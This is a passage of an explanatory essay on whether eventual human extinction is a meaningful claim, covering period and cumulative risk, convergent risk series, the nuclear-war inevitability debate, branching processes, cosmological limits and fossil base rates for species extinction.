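# Is "humanity will go extinct eventually" a useful claim? Long horizons, base rates and conditional risk estimates

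## The claim and the quantities needed to judge it

Human extinction means that no human beings remain. It could result from natural events, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano eruption, or from human technology, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Philosophers, forecasters and risk analysts have tried to estimate how likely it is, usually over the next century or so. Over very long periods, the outcome seems less uncertain. The sun will run out of fuel in a few billion years, and many physicists expect the universe itself to end in heat death, a state with no usable energy left. "Humanity will go extinct eventually" therefore seems about as safe as a prediction can be, but people disagree about whether it is useful.

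In *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus briefly sets aside the claim that humanity will eventually go extinct. His title is a half-joking shorthand for the probability that everybody dies, usually because of AI. Marcus grants that this probability eventually reaches one, since any descendants we have will die with the universe. But he says people who quote a p(doom) mean the chance of extinction soon, perhaps within a hundred years. He also quotes Aryeh Englander, a graduate student working on such estimates, who thinks the number matters only in connection with particular decisions. Someone with a higher estimate, for example, will accept larger sacrifices to reduce it. The claim of eventual extinction fails that test, because a probability that stays at one whatever anybody does gives no reason to prefer one way of reducing it to another.

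Others think the certainty itself should change what people do. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, argues that if extinction appears inevitable, that is a reason to focus more on short-term impacts. One version of the EA Forum's *Human extinction* entry used stronger wording, a reason to "abandon long-term perspectives", which an editor later cut. In *'Humanity'*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers a different conclusion from the same premise. If what people value in humanity is its science, art and flourishing, and machines could carry these on, then perhaps, since human extinction will almost certainly happen one day, more effort should go into making these things outlast us and less into delaying extinction. She does not accept the supposition about what people value herself. The same premise can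 therefore support both caring less about the far future and planning for what comes after humans, which suggests that each argument's conclusion depends mostly on its ethical assumptions.

The standard illustration comes from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe will one day break apart. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, interviewed in Central Florida Public Media's *A Philosopher's Afterlife* (2013), finds the scene comical when the end is billions of years away, but thinks Alvy might have a point if it were 10 or 20 years away. Mark Johnston, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, likewise separates the dismay of people who believe they live in the last days from dismay at the mere fact that there will be a last day. These examples describe people's reactions, which can be mistaken. Still, the cases differ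 in when the end comes, and the claim that humanity will go extinct eventually gives no date.

### Three claims that share a sentence

Let *T* be the time at which extinction happens. "Humanity will go extinct" can then mean any of these:

- **Eventual extinction:** extinction happens at some time, so *T* is finite. No observation can refute this. If humans are still around in a million years, a defender of the claim can ask for a longer wait.
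- **Dated extinction:** extinction happens before a given date, so *T* falls within a horizon, the period over which someone counts the risk. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a user called jzima (2017), in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, posed a question of this kind; in October 2025 the forecast stood at 1%, with about 1,800 forecasters taking part.
- **Premature extinction:** extinction happens sooner than it need have. This requires a comparison with how long humanity could otherwise have lasted.

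Extinction by a given date implies eventual extinction, but the reverse does not hold. Much confusion comes from figures that don't clearly fit any of the three. Effective Altruism Concepts notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the odds of human extinction above 25% without giving a date. That would be an oddly low estimate of eventual extinction for anyone who expects the heat death of the universe. Bostrom presumably meant premature extinction, since he defines existential risk in those terms, but a reader cannot tell how much of the risk falls in this century.

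In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why the word "premature" is needed here. She first considers defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, but rejects this definition, partly because heat death makes extinction inevitable. If humanity lasted as long as thermodynamics allows, nobody could have chosen otherwise, so its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense relevant to a decision. The term should therefore cover only early extinction.

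This is a point about definition. It doesn't settle whether earlier extinction is worse, which Greaves acknowledges is controversial, or what counts as "early". Measured against the physical limit, an extinction a billion years from now would still be premature, as would practically every other extinction anyone worries about. People choosing between policies need to know how likely extinction is by some nearer date if they act, and how likely it is if they do not.

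### Period risk, cumulative risk and survival

Making that comparison takes a few quantities that ordinary talk about "the risk of extinction" runs together.

*Period risk*, *r*, is the chance that humanity goes extinct within one period, such as a year or a century, given that it survives to the start of that period. *Survival probability*, *S(N)*, is the chance that humanity still exists after *N* periods. *Cumulative risk*, 1 − *S(N)*, is the chance that humanity goes extinct within those *N* periods.

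To survive two centuries humanity must survive the first and then, having done so, survive the second. The chances multiply. If the period risk is the same every time, each period contributes a factor of 1 − *r*, and

*S(N)* = (1 − *r*)^*N*.

If the risk varies, the probability of surviving *N* periods is still the product of the probabilities of surviving each one: *S(N)* = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)…(1 − *r*ₙ). A constant risk of 1% per century is an example chosen for easy arithmetic, not an estimate.

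| Horizon | Survival probability | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99% | 1% |
| 1,000 years | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 10,000 years | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 100,000 years | 0.004% | 99.996% |

If the risk of extinction is 1% per century, the cumulative risk reaches 50% after roughly 6,900 years. Adding up the percentages is a fair approximation over ten centuries, giving 10% instead of the correct 9.6%, but over a thousand centuries it gives an impossible 1,000%.

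Halving the risk from 1% to 0.5% per century nearly halves the cumulative risk over 1,000 years, from 9.6% to 4.9%. Over 100,000 years, cumulative risk barely changes, falling from 99.996% to 99.3%, but the probability of survival rises about 150-fold, from 0.004% to 0.67%. Both descriptions are correct, so whether the two worlds look similar or very different over a long horizon depends on whether one compares cumulative risk or survival probability.

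Period risk is also easy to confuse with the chance, estimated today, that extinction will happen in a particular century. If the risk is a constant 1% per century, the chance that extinction happens in the eleventh century from now is about 0.9%, because humanity must first survive the ten centuries before it. People alive at the start of that century would still face a 1% risk of extinction during it.

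The *hazard rate* is the period risk for a very short period, expressed as a rate per year. A constant risk of 1% per century is a hazard rate of about 0.01% per year. The difference between hazard rate and period risk matters mainly when risk is high. For example, a period risk of 50% per century corresponds to a constant hazard rate of 0.69 per century, because the hazard applies only to surviving cases, which become fewer as the century goes on.

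A *conditional estimate* is a probability of extinction given that something else is true, such as survival to a date, an event, or a choice. Period risk, for example, is conditional on survival to the start of the period. The usual notation, as in Marcus's p(doom | superintelligence), uses a bar to mean "given". Conditional and unconditional estimates can differ widely without contradicting each other. Besides the 1% chance of extinction before 2100, Metaculus showed a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million by 2100, though this estimate came from a much smaller group of 44 forecasters. The two figures are consistent if such a collapse is unlikely.

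### The comparison with a life table

Death rates are useful even though everyone dies. A life table lists, for each age, the proportion of people alive at that age who die before their next birthday. These are period risks, and multiplying the chances of surviving each year gives the chance of reaching any later age. An insurer prices a one-year policy by the risk for that year. A doctor choosing between two treatments may compare how many patients are alive after five years, and rightly ignores the fact that every patient eventually dies, since that is true under both treatments.

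Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes an early example. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Their probability of surviving six years was therefore about 64%, which corresponds to an average risk of death of about 7.2% a year.

The analogy shows that asking when an end will come can be useful even if the end is certain. But it doesn't entirely undermine the view that certainty matters, since people write wills because they know they will die, at whatever age. Finneron-Burns's suggestion about making art and science outlast humans is a kind of will for the species, and it would make sense for the same reason, provided one thinks there are suitable heirs.

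The comparison fails because the evidence is different. Graunt could count a whole city's deaths, but nobody has observed an extinction of our own species, and no human could record one afterwards. The Cosmos Institute essay points out that if Graunt had doubled his figure for child mortality, the parish registers would have exposed the error. Nothing comparable could show that a 30% estimate of extinction was wrong, because the estimate allows for both survival and extinction. There is also no agreed set of similar cases from which to calculate a base rate, the frequency of an outcome among comparable cases. Extinction through AI could be classed as a new technology going wrong or as a catastrophe for a whole species, and each description suggests a different number. An insurer can also be wrong about one customer and still be right about the average, but humanity is a single case, so there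 is no average to be right about.

Marcus answers part of this by arguing that such objections confuse how well people can know a risk with how large it is, and that a danger can exist even if nobody can measure it. That seems right, and it counts against confident low estimates as much as confident high ones. But it doesn't justify any particular estimate. It is sensible to want to know humanity's risk of extinction over a given period, but any estimate has to come from something other than a record of deaths.

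### Who counts as human

All of this assumes that one could tell whether humanity had gone extinct. That is harder than it was for the dodo, because it depends on which descendants count as humanity, and writers on the subject differ widely on that.

Émile Torres, writing in Salon (2023), separates *terminal extinction*, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out forever, from *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Torres adds *normative extinction*, in which successors exist but lack some important attribute. Greaves thinks the biological species is the wrong thing to track, because if humans evolved into a different species, or if intelligent, sentient machines took their place, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She tracks the end of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life" instead. Finneron-Burns defines humanity as human bodies together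 with reason, culture and flourishing, so it ends if machines replace us, however well the machines do. It also ends if a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves but never rebuild the population, or if a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason.

Forecasting sites need something they can settle. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* borrows a definition from Metaculus, under which a human is any biological creature descended from people of about the year 2000 through a chain of live births, or able to interbreed with them. AIs and emulated minds do not count, and one living human anywhere is enough for the answer "no". The definitions give quite different verdicts on the same events:

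| Has extinction happened if… | *Homo sapiens* only | Manifold | Greaves | Finneron-Burns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humans evolve, by ordinary births, into a new species? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| sentient, intelligent machines replace humans? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| two people survive and cannot rebuild? | No | No | No | Yes |
| a virus permanently destroys human reason? | No | No | Arguably | Yes |

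The choice of definition affects how much the claim of eventual extinction tells us. In *Will humans go extinct?*, published in The Conversation, the palaeontologist Nicholas Longrich argues from the fossil record that human extinction is inevitable and the only question is when. He also mentions that some extinct species left descendants. If *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into something else, the species would be extinct in the narrow sense even though the change had killed no one. The narrow meaning therefore makes eventual extinction easiest to establish and least alarming. A broader meaning, which requires that our successors die out too, makes the likely date later, and certainty then has to rest on something like heat death, which no successor could survive. A commenter under *Taboo P(doom)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it would be a cosmic tragedy if nothing replaced us, or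 only machines of no moral value did, but "maybe not so bad" if our replacements were conscious machines with a rich culture, since we were all going to die anyway. Many people would find that second outcome just as bad, and a probability of extinction is hard to use until its author has said which outcomes it covers.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Greaves gives examples in which people survive. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population at subsistence level that never recovers advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might use technology to take permanent control of the world. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large share of the expected value of humanity's future, which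 is the average value of possible futures, each weighted by its probability. She suggests 90% as the threshold and thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

The breadth of "existential catastrophe" makes it harder to write forecasting questions about. In *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, Jhrosenberg recalls that a team drafting such questions at first wanted a definition close to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviews with experts, the team struggled to write satisfactory criteria for when that had happened. Extinction is much easier to check because the only criterion is whether any humans are alive.

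Within a single century, existential catastrophe must be at least as likely as premature extinction, because premature extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe. Over unlimited time, extinction can be more likely than existential catastrophe. Extinction may be certain even if existential catastrophe never happens, because humanity could do well for as long as physics permits and then end along with everything else.

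## When eventual extinction has probability one

If the risk of extinction per century stays constant, or at least never drops below some fixed level above zero, the probability of survival shrinks towards zero and extinction is certain over unlimited time. This is true however small that level is, and even if we don't know what it is. If the risk keeps falling, whether extinction is certain depends on how fast the risk falls. The common claim that any yearly risk above zero makes extinction certain eventually is therefore false as a general rule.

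### How fast the risk has to fall

Suppose the risk of extinction is 1/2 in the first century, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving three centuries is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, which equals 1/4 because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. In general, the chance of surviving through the century in which the risk is 1/*N* is also 1/*N*. The risk eventually drops below any given level, but the chance that anyone is left to benefit also falls toward zero, so eventual extinction is still certain.

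Squaring the denominators, so that the risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, makes eventual extinction uncertain. The chances of surviving each century are then 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and multiplying them in turn gives cumulative survival probabilities of 3/4, 2/3 and 5/8. After the century with risk 1/*N*², the cumulative probability is (*N* + 1)/(2*N*), which approaches 1/2 as *N* grows. Humanity would face some risk of extinction in every century but have an even chance of never going extinct.

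| Centuries | Survival if the risk is always 1% | Survival if risks are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4… | Survival if risks are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.1% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Without end | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The difference is whether the period risks add up to a finite total. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … diverges, meaning that it grows past every limit. It grows slowly, but 1/3 and 1/4 together exceed 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … converges, never getting past about 0.645. Provided that no single period has a risk of 100%, extinction is certain if the sum diverges and not certain if it converges.

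Both halves of that result have short proofs. For any risk *r*, the chance of surviving, 1 − *r*, is at most *e*^(−*r*), where *e* is about 2.718. The probability of surviving *N* periods is the product of these chances, so it is at most *e* raised to minus the sum of the risks, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. For the other half, the chance that extinction happens in any of a set of periods is at most the sum of their risks. If the sum converges, the risks after some date add up to less than 1/2. If humanity reaches that date, it has a better than even chance of lasting for ever. The chance of reaching it is also above zero, because only finitely many periods come before it and humanity could survive each one.

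An eventual extinction probability of one implies little about the risk over any particular period. Suppose that in two worlds the risk per century falls with the inverse square of time for a million centuries, until it is about one in a trillion. After that, it keeps falling in the same way in the first world but stays at one in a trillion in the second. Eventual extinction is certain only in the second world, yet the two are identical for the first hundred million years, so no record from that period could distinguish them.

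With the series 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, humanity's life expectancy is infinite, even though extinction is certain and has an even chance of coming in the first century. The average number of centuries survived is the sum of the survival probabilities, which is again 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, and that sum is infinite. A small chance of extremely long survival pulls up the average. Someone who knew only that extinction had probability one could not tell that half of that probability fell in the first century.

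### The nuclear-war debate

People argued for decades over this reasoning as applied to nuclear war. The mathematics is the same if "humanity survives the year" becomes "the year passes without a nuclear war".

An early and much-quoted statement came in 1960 from the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow, in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. Snow described two courses. The first was to restrict nuclear arms, starting with an agreement to stop testing, which he admitted carried risks. In the second, there would be no test agreement, the American and Soviet arms race would accelerate and other countries would join in. Snow said that some of the bombs would then go off within ten years at most, "through accident, or folly, or madness". In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) recalls Snow as having said that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical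 certainty", but that phrase is not in Snow's text, and his claim was narrower.

Snow's certainty was therefore conditional, and because he gave a date, he could be proved wrong. In the ten years to 1970, no bomb went off except in tests. But in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to ban all tests except those underground. Half of Snow's condition had therefore failed, though the arms race went on and China acquired the bomb, so it would be unfair to call the prediction refuted. Snow reasoned that enough weapons in enough hands must produce an explosion, but that argument gives no date, and the ten years came from his own judgement.

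Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known as an inventor of public-key cryptography, set out the full argument for inevitability in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985). He treated the world as being in one of two states, global war or armed defence. Before nuclear weapons, he wrote, the world could move between them, entering global war in 1914 and 1939 and leaving it in 1918 and 1945. With nuclear weapons, he argued, people should act on the assumption that the world would not return from global war. That makes global war an *absorbing state*, one that can be entered but never left. If the yearly chance of entering it is above zero, he concluded, the world must end up there.

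Hellman compared this to Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver. The chance of being shot is 16.7% on the first pull, 66.5% within six and 97.4% within twenty. His later essay *Nuclear War* added a revolver with 600 chambers. A player can expect to live a hundred times as long with it, but if he plays every day, this "does not change the inevitability" of being shot. That is correct if the number of chambers stays the same. But Hellman also wrote in 1985 that it makes no difference if the probability varies with time, which is wrong. A player who could add chambers fast enough between pulls would have a real chance of never being shot.

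Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, is more careful. He writes that even a very low yearly likelihood leads to near certainty over enough years, but he adds the word "nondecreasing" in brackets, which makes the statement true by ruling out the cases in which the argument fails. The condition is stronger than necessary, since yearly risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on decrease and still lead to certainty.

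In *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989), Rudolf Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues calculated how reducing the yearly risk of nuclear war affects the probability that one ever happens. If each year's risk is the same fraction of the previous year's, that probability stays below one, whatever the starting risk, because the yearly risks form a geometric series with a finite sum.

Nye quotes an example that the physicist Richard Garwin gave in *Harper's Magazine* in 1985. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% this year, and people cut it each year to 80% of the previous year's level, the cumulative risk for all time is 5%. That figure is the sum of the annual risks, 1% ÷ (1 − 0.8). Multiplying the annual probabilities of avoiding war gives a more accurate figure of 4.9%. About nine-tenths of this risk falls in the first ten years.

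The result is quite sensitive to the speed of the reduction. All the figures below start from a yearly risk of 1%.

| Each year's risk, as a share of the year before | Probability that war ever happens |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 80% (Garwin's case) | 4.9% |
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 99.996% |
| 100% (no reduction) | 100% |

Avenhaus and colleagues stress that the reduction factor matters more than the starting risk. Doubling Garwin's starting risk to 2% raises the total risk only from 4.9% to 9.6%. Keeping the starting risk at 1% but cutting it by only one part in a hundred each year raises the total to 63%. The last rows of the table also show that a probability below one may not be reassuring. With a cut of one part in a thousand each year, war is not strictly certain, but the difference is too small to matter for planning.

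Avenhaus and colleagues also found that the probability goes back to one if the percentage by which people cut the risk itself shrinks at a constant rate. Suppose they cut the risk by 20% in the first year, 10% in the next, then 5%, 2.5% and so on. The risk falls every year but levels off at about 65% of where it started, so a yearly risk of 1% ends up near 0.65%. This seems a fairly realistic picture of safety work, since people would take the easy measures first and make smaller gains after that. Reducing the risk every year is therefore not enough to escape the argument. Hellman wrote in *On the Probability of Nuclear War* that the only survival strategy is to keep reducing the probability, "driving it ever closer to zero". That is nearly right, but yearly risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also get ever closer to zero, and they still give an eventual probability of one.

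Hellman added a third, safe state to his model, a "world beyond war", which, like war, would be permanent once reached. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of global war and a 1% chance of moving to this safe state. The two are equally likely and whichever happens first is final, so the probability of war is 50%, even though the yearly risk stays at 1% while the world remains in armed defence. If the chance of reaching the safe state were 4% a year, the probability of war would be 20%.

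This version of the argument depends on safety being permanent, and one of Hellman's points counts against that. He argued that scrapping every existing weapon would not change the logic, because people would still know how to build new ones. If so, a world beyond war could relapse. If it has any fixed yearly chance of relapse, global war becomes certain again, at a later date. Similarly, the time of perils hypothesis holds that the risk of extinction will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, but if that level is above zero, extinction is still certain eventually.

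Nye objects that the inevitability argument's comparison with coin flips is misleading because it treats each year's risk as independent of the others, when human affairs are more like loaded dice. The Cuban missile crisis made war more likely in 1962 and, because it frightened the leaders involved, less likely in 1963.

The history seems right, but the chances of survival multiply even if the periods influence one another, because each period's risk already reflects whatever people learned from surviving earlier ones. Those lessons keep eventual war from being certain only if they reduce the risk quickly enough and for long enough. If every crisis halves the risk, but it rises back to 1% as memories fade, war is still certain in the long run.

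Nye makes two mathematical errors, both of which make the case for inevitability look stronger than it is. He says that a 1% chance of nuclear war in forty years becomes 99% after eight thousand years. The correct figure is about 87%, and reaching 99% would take more than eighteen thousand years. He also leaves unchallenged the claim by advocates of inevitability that even halving the risk every year would not help, since it never reaches zero. Their argument fails in this case, because a yearly risk that starts at 1% and halves each year adds up to only 2% over all time.

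The mathematics doesn't determine which of these patterns nuclear risk has followed, and the evidence is poor. The Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets to show how close the world is to catastrophe, started at seven minutes to midnight in 1947. It moved to two minutes in 1953 and to seventeen in 1991. Scouras has many complaints about the clock, including that nobody has defined its scale, but he thinks it captured the broad trends, which went in both directions. People also disagree about the level of risk. Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war during the Cuban crisis at between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy later put it at no more than 1 in 100. In a 2005 survey, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and the 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%.

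Garwin's schedule, at least, looks implausible as a description of the actual risk. If the yearly risk had been 1% in 1985 and had fallen by 20% every year, it would have been about 1 in 300,000 by 2021. That year, Hellman dismissed a yearly risk of one in a million as far too optimistic in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Few people who study nuclear war would put the risk much closer to one in a million than to 1 in 1,000.

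Hellman's later writing is more cautious about long periods. A course handout, Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, warns that a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is not the same as an expectation of surviving a thousand years, because the risk varies. In the Bulletin he restricts his estimate to the next year, since major events would change the risk over a million years. This is sensible, but without extrapolating today's risk he can no longer prove that war is inevitable, because the proof depends on the risk in all future years.

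Even if nuclear war is certain to happen eventually, concluding that extinction is also certain requires a further assumption. Hellman assumed that humanity would not recover from a global nuclear war, and he defended this as the kind of worst-case assumption that good engineers make. Scouras rejects it because he sees no credible scenario in which humans fail to survive and repopulate the earth. If he is right, extinction by nuclear war is certain only if wars keep recurring and each one carries some minimum chance of killing everyone.

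### Populations that keep multiplying

So far humanity has been treated as a single unit that either survives a period or does not. Natural risks such as asteroid impacts do not fall over time just because people have survived them. For a species confined to one planet with no means of protection, the risk in each period therefore never drops below some positive level, and eventual extinction is certain. The case is different for a species spread over many places, because it goes extinct only if the population in every place dies out.

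Suppose that in each generation a settlement either fails, with chance 1/4, or becomes two settlements, with chance 3/4. Each settlement's fate is independent of the others. Mathematicians call this a *branching process*. Let *q* be the probability that the line starting from one settlement eventually dies out. Either the settlement fails at once, or it becomes two and both of their lines die out, so

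*q* = 1/4 + (3/4)*q*².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/3. The chance that the line has died out is 25% after one generation. Putting 25% into the right-hand side gives 29.7% after two generations, and repeating the step gives 31.6% and then 32.5%. The chance approaches 1/3 but never exceeds it, so the probability of eventual extinction is 1/3. If there were ten settlements at the start, all ten lines would have to die out, which has probability (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000.

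Each settlement in this example faces a 25% risk in every generation, so the rule that any fixed risk eventually becomes a certainty applies to each settlement, but not to the population as a whole, because the population's risk falls as it grows. Given that somebody is alive at the start of a generation, the risk that everyone dies out during it is 25% in the first generation, 6.3% in the second, 2.7% in the third and 1.3% in the fourth, and it roughly halves each generation after that. Garwin wanted policy to reduce the risk by a steady factor, and here the growing number of settlements does that without any settlement becoming safer.

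The subject began in the 1870s, when the English scientist Francis Galton asked how likely a family surname was to die out. The clergyman and mathematician Henry Watson wrote down an equation of the kind above, noticed that 1 always satisfies it, and concluded that every surname must eventually disappear. He overlooked the smaller solution that exists when families have, on average, more than one son who passes on the name. In that case, the smaller solution is the correct probability of extinction, and a surname has a chance of lasting forever.

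That average also determines whether extinction is certain in the settlement example. With a 1/4 chance of failure, a settlement leaves 1.5 successors on average. If the chance of failure were 40%, the average would be 1.2 and the probability of extinction would rise to 2/3. At 50%, the average would be one and extinction would be certain, even though the expected number of settlements would stay the same from one generation to the next.

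The Swedish mathematician Peter Jagers and others proved a more general result, which does not need the settlements to be alike or independent. Suppose that, for every size, a population below that size has at least some minimum chance of dying out, though the minimum may be tiny for large sizes. Then with probability one the population either dies out or grows without bound. The reasoning resembles Hellman's. A population that kept returning to a size below one million, say, would face that minimum chance each time, so with probability one it would eventually die out. To survive for ever, a population must eventually stay above any given size.

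A population with a permanent ceiling is therefore certain to go extinct, however high the ceiling is, but the wait can be extremely long. For example, a population might have twenty settlements, each with an independent 25% chance of failing in any century, and survivors who always restore the number to twenty before the next century begins. It goes extinct only if all twenty fail in the same century, which has a chance of about one in a trillion. The average wait is about 110 trillion years, some 8,000 times the present age of the universe, so the certainty of extinction would give this population little reason to worry.

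Those figures depend on settlements dying out independently of one another. Suppose we add a risk that destroys all of them at once, such as a disease that travels with people, or a weapon that one settlement could use against all the others. Let its chance be 1 in 1,000 per generation, which is 250 times smaller than the risk each settlement faces on its own. Then the probability that anyone survives *N* generations is at most 0.999^*N*, however many settlements there are, so eventual extinction again has probability one. In the branching example, the survival probability would be about 25% after a thousand generations instead of 67%, and 0.003% after ten thousand.

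The shared risk therefore determines the long-run outcome, even when it is much the smaller of the two. Spreading out protects people against disasters that stay in one place. It does not by itself protect them against a disaster that can reach every settlement, and it might make such a disaster more likely if more settlements meant more people able to start one. Indefinite survival would be possible only if the shared risk fell fast enough for its sum over time to converge, which is the same question as for nuclear war, on a larger scale.

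### What physics permits

A population that grows without bound needs unlimited room, matter and energy, or some way of doing without them. Leaving the solar system would let humanity survive the death of the sun. New stars may keep forming for about 100 trillion years. After that, survivors would have to live on whatever energy they had stored, in a universe that keeps getting colder and emptier.

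The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in *Time Without End* (1979) that this need not be fatal. He assumed that the universe expands for ever and that life could take forms other than flesh and blood, including beings that think more slowly as their surroundings cool. On his reckoning, the energy needed for each thought falls in proportion to temperature, so a being that kept cooling could have an infinite number of thoughts on a finite store of energy. As in the convergent risk series, infinitely many nonzero terms add up to a finite sum, here of energy rather than risk. A very cold body gets rid of waste heat too slowly to think continuously, so Dyson proposed that the being hibernate for longer and longer stretches and radiate heat while asleep. He calculated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could keep going for ever on about as much energy as the sun gives off in eight hours.

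In the late 1990s, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000), argued that this rules out Dyson's scheme if the acceleration continues. Distant galaxies recede out of reach, so any civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter and energy. An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, far below anything in nature today but above zero. A being that can't cool below that temperature needs some minimum amount of energy for each thought, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. Krauss and Starkman also argued that hibernation would fail even without the acceleration, since whatever wakes the sleepers uses energy too. Dyson replied that this last argument applied to digital forms of life but not to analogue ones.

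On the standard view of the cosmos, Krauss and Starkman seem to have the stronger argument. Finite reachable matter also limits the number of settlements, and by Jagers's result a population with a permanent limit on its size dies out. But the conclusion assumes that the universe's expansion never stops accelerating, which nobody can check. It also covers any descendants at all, including the machines or clouds of dust that Dyson was willing to consider. If "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, these arguments concern a time by which the species would probably have been gone for most of the universe's history.

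There are two different reasons for saying that extinction has probability one. The first is physical, since energy will run out whatever anyone does. The second is a risk that recurs forever without falling fast enough, which people may be able to change. Nye makes the same distinction when he says that nobody can stop the sun running out of fuel, but that people can affect the chance of a nuclear winter. Hellman's claim that war was inevitable was of the second kind. He wrote that war was certain "on our current path", and he meant it as a reason to leave that path. A reader who thought war was inevitable in the way the sun's end is would conclude instead that nothing could be done.

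If physics does set a limit, eventual extinction has probability one whether the risks are convergent or divergent, but the chance of reaching the limit differs. If the limit is 100 trillion years (a trillion centuries) away, humanity has a 50% chance of reaching it with risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on in successive centuries. With risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance is about one in a trillion, and with a constant 1% per century it is practically zero.

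## What base rates say about extinction

Even if extinction is certain in the long run, the risk in any given century could be large or tiny. The fate of other species is the obvious place to look for a figure. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts the share of species that have died out at over 99%.

The fact that over 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct is good evidence that humanity will eventually go extinct, but almost no evidence of when, because those extinctions accumulated over hundreds of millions of years. Estimating a rate requires knowing how long species last. Suppose for simplicity that the number of species alive at any one time has stayed the same for the past 541 million years, roughly the period with plentiful animal fossils. If species last 5 million years on average, 99.1% of all those that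 ever lived would be extinct by now. If they last only 100,000 years, the share would be 99.98%. The two shares are almost the same, but the risk per century is about 0.002% in the first case and 0.1% in the second, which is fifty times higher.

### How long species last

Palaeontologists estimate a species' duration from the ages of its oldest and youngest known fossils. If the risk of extinction is constant, the yearly risk is one divided by the average duration in years, so species that last a million years on average face a yearly risk of one in a million, or 0.01% per century. Biologists usually express this as one extinction per million species-years, meaning that one extinction is expected each year among a million species.

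Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates, including 0.4 and 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. These correspond to average species durations of about 2.5 million years and 560,000 years. Hominins, the group made up of humans and our extinct close relatives, seem to have died out somewhat faster than most mammals. *Homo erectus* lasted over 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, but the median hominin species spans only about 620,000 years of the fossil record. That is probably too short, since nobody is likely to find the first or last member of a species, and correcting for the gaps raises the median to 970,000 years. If the risk is constant, this corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, so it would have to survive about another 670,000 years to reach the corrected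 median.

All of these are estimates of the *background extinction rate*, the rate in ordinary times without human interference. In *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) estimated it to measure how much people have raised the extinction rate of other species. They argued that the usual benchmark of 1 extinction per million species-years is too high and that about 0.1 is more likely. Fossils gave them only coarse dates, mostly for hard-bodied sea animals and for genera (groups of related species) instead of single species. So they also used family trees reconstructed from molecular data, whose shape shows how fast lineages split and, much less reliably, how often they die out. Their median estimates for various land plants and animals ran from 0.023 to 0.135. The lowest, for mammals, implies that the average mammal species lasts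 more than 40 million years, which is hard to reconcile with the fossils. Biologists disagree about whether such trees can reveal extinction rates at all.

Part of the gap may come from different definitions of extinction. A species' fossil duration also ends if its members change so much that palaeontologists give the later ones a new name. Biologists call this *pseudoextinction*, because the population never died out. The same lineage continues on a family tree built from molecular data. For example, the species from which *Homo sapiens* evolved no longer exists, but everyone alive today descends from it. Fossil durations are therefore a suitable guide to how long *Homo sapiens* in the narrow sense will last, but they exaggerate the risk for anyone who, like Greaves, would count evolved descendants as survivors.

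### Whether a lineage's age matters

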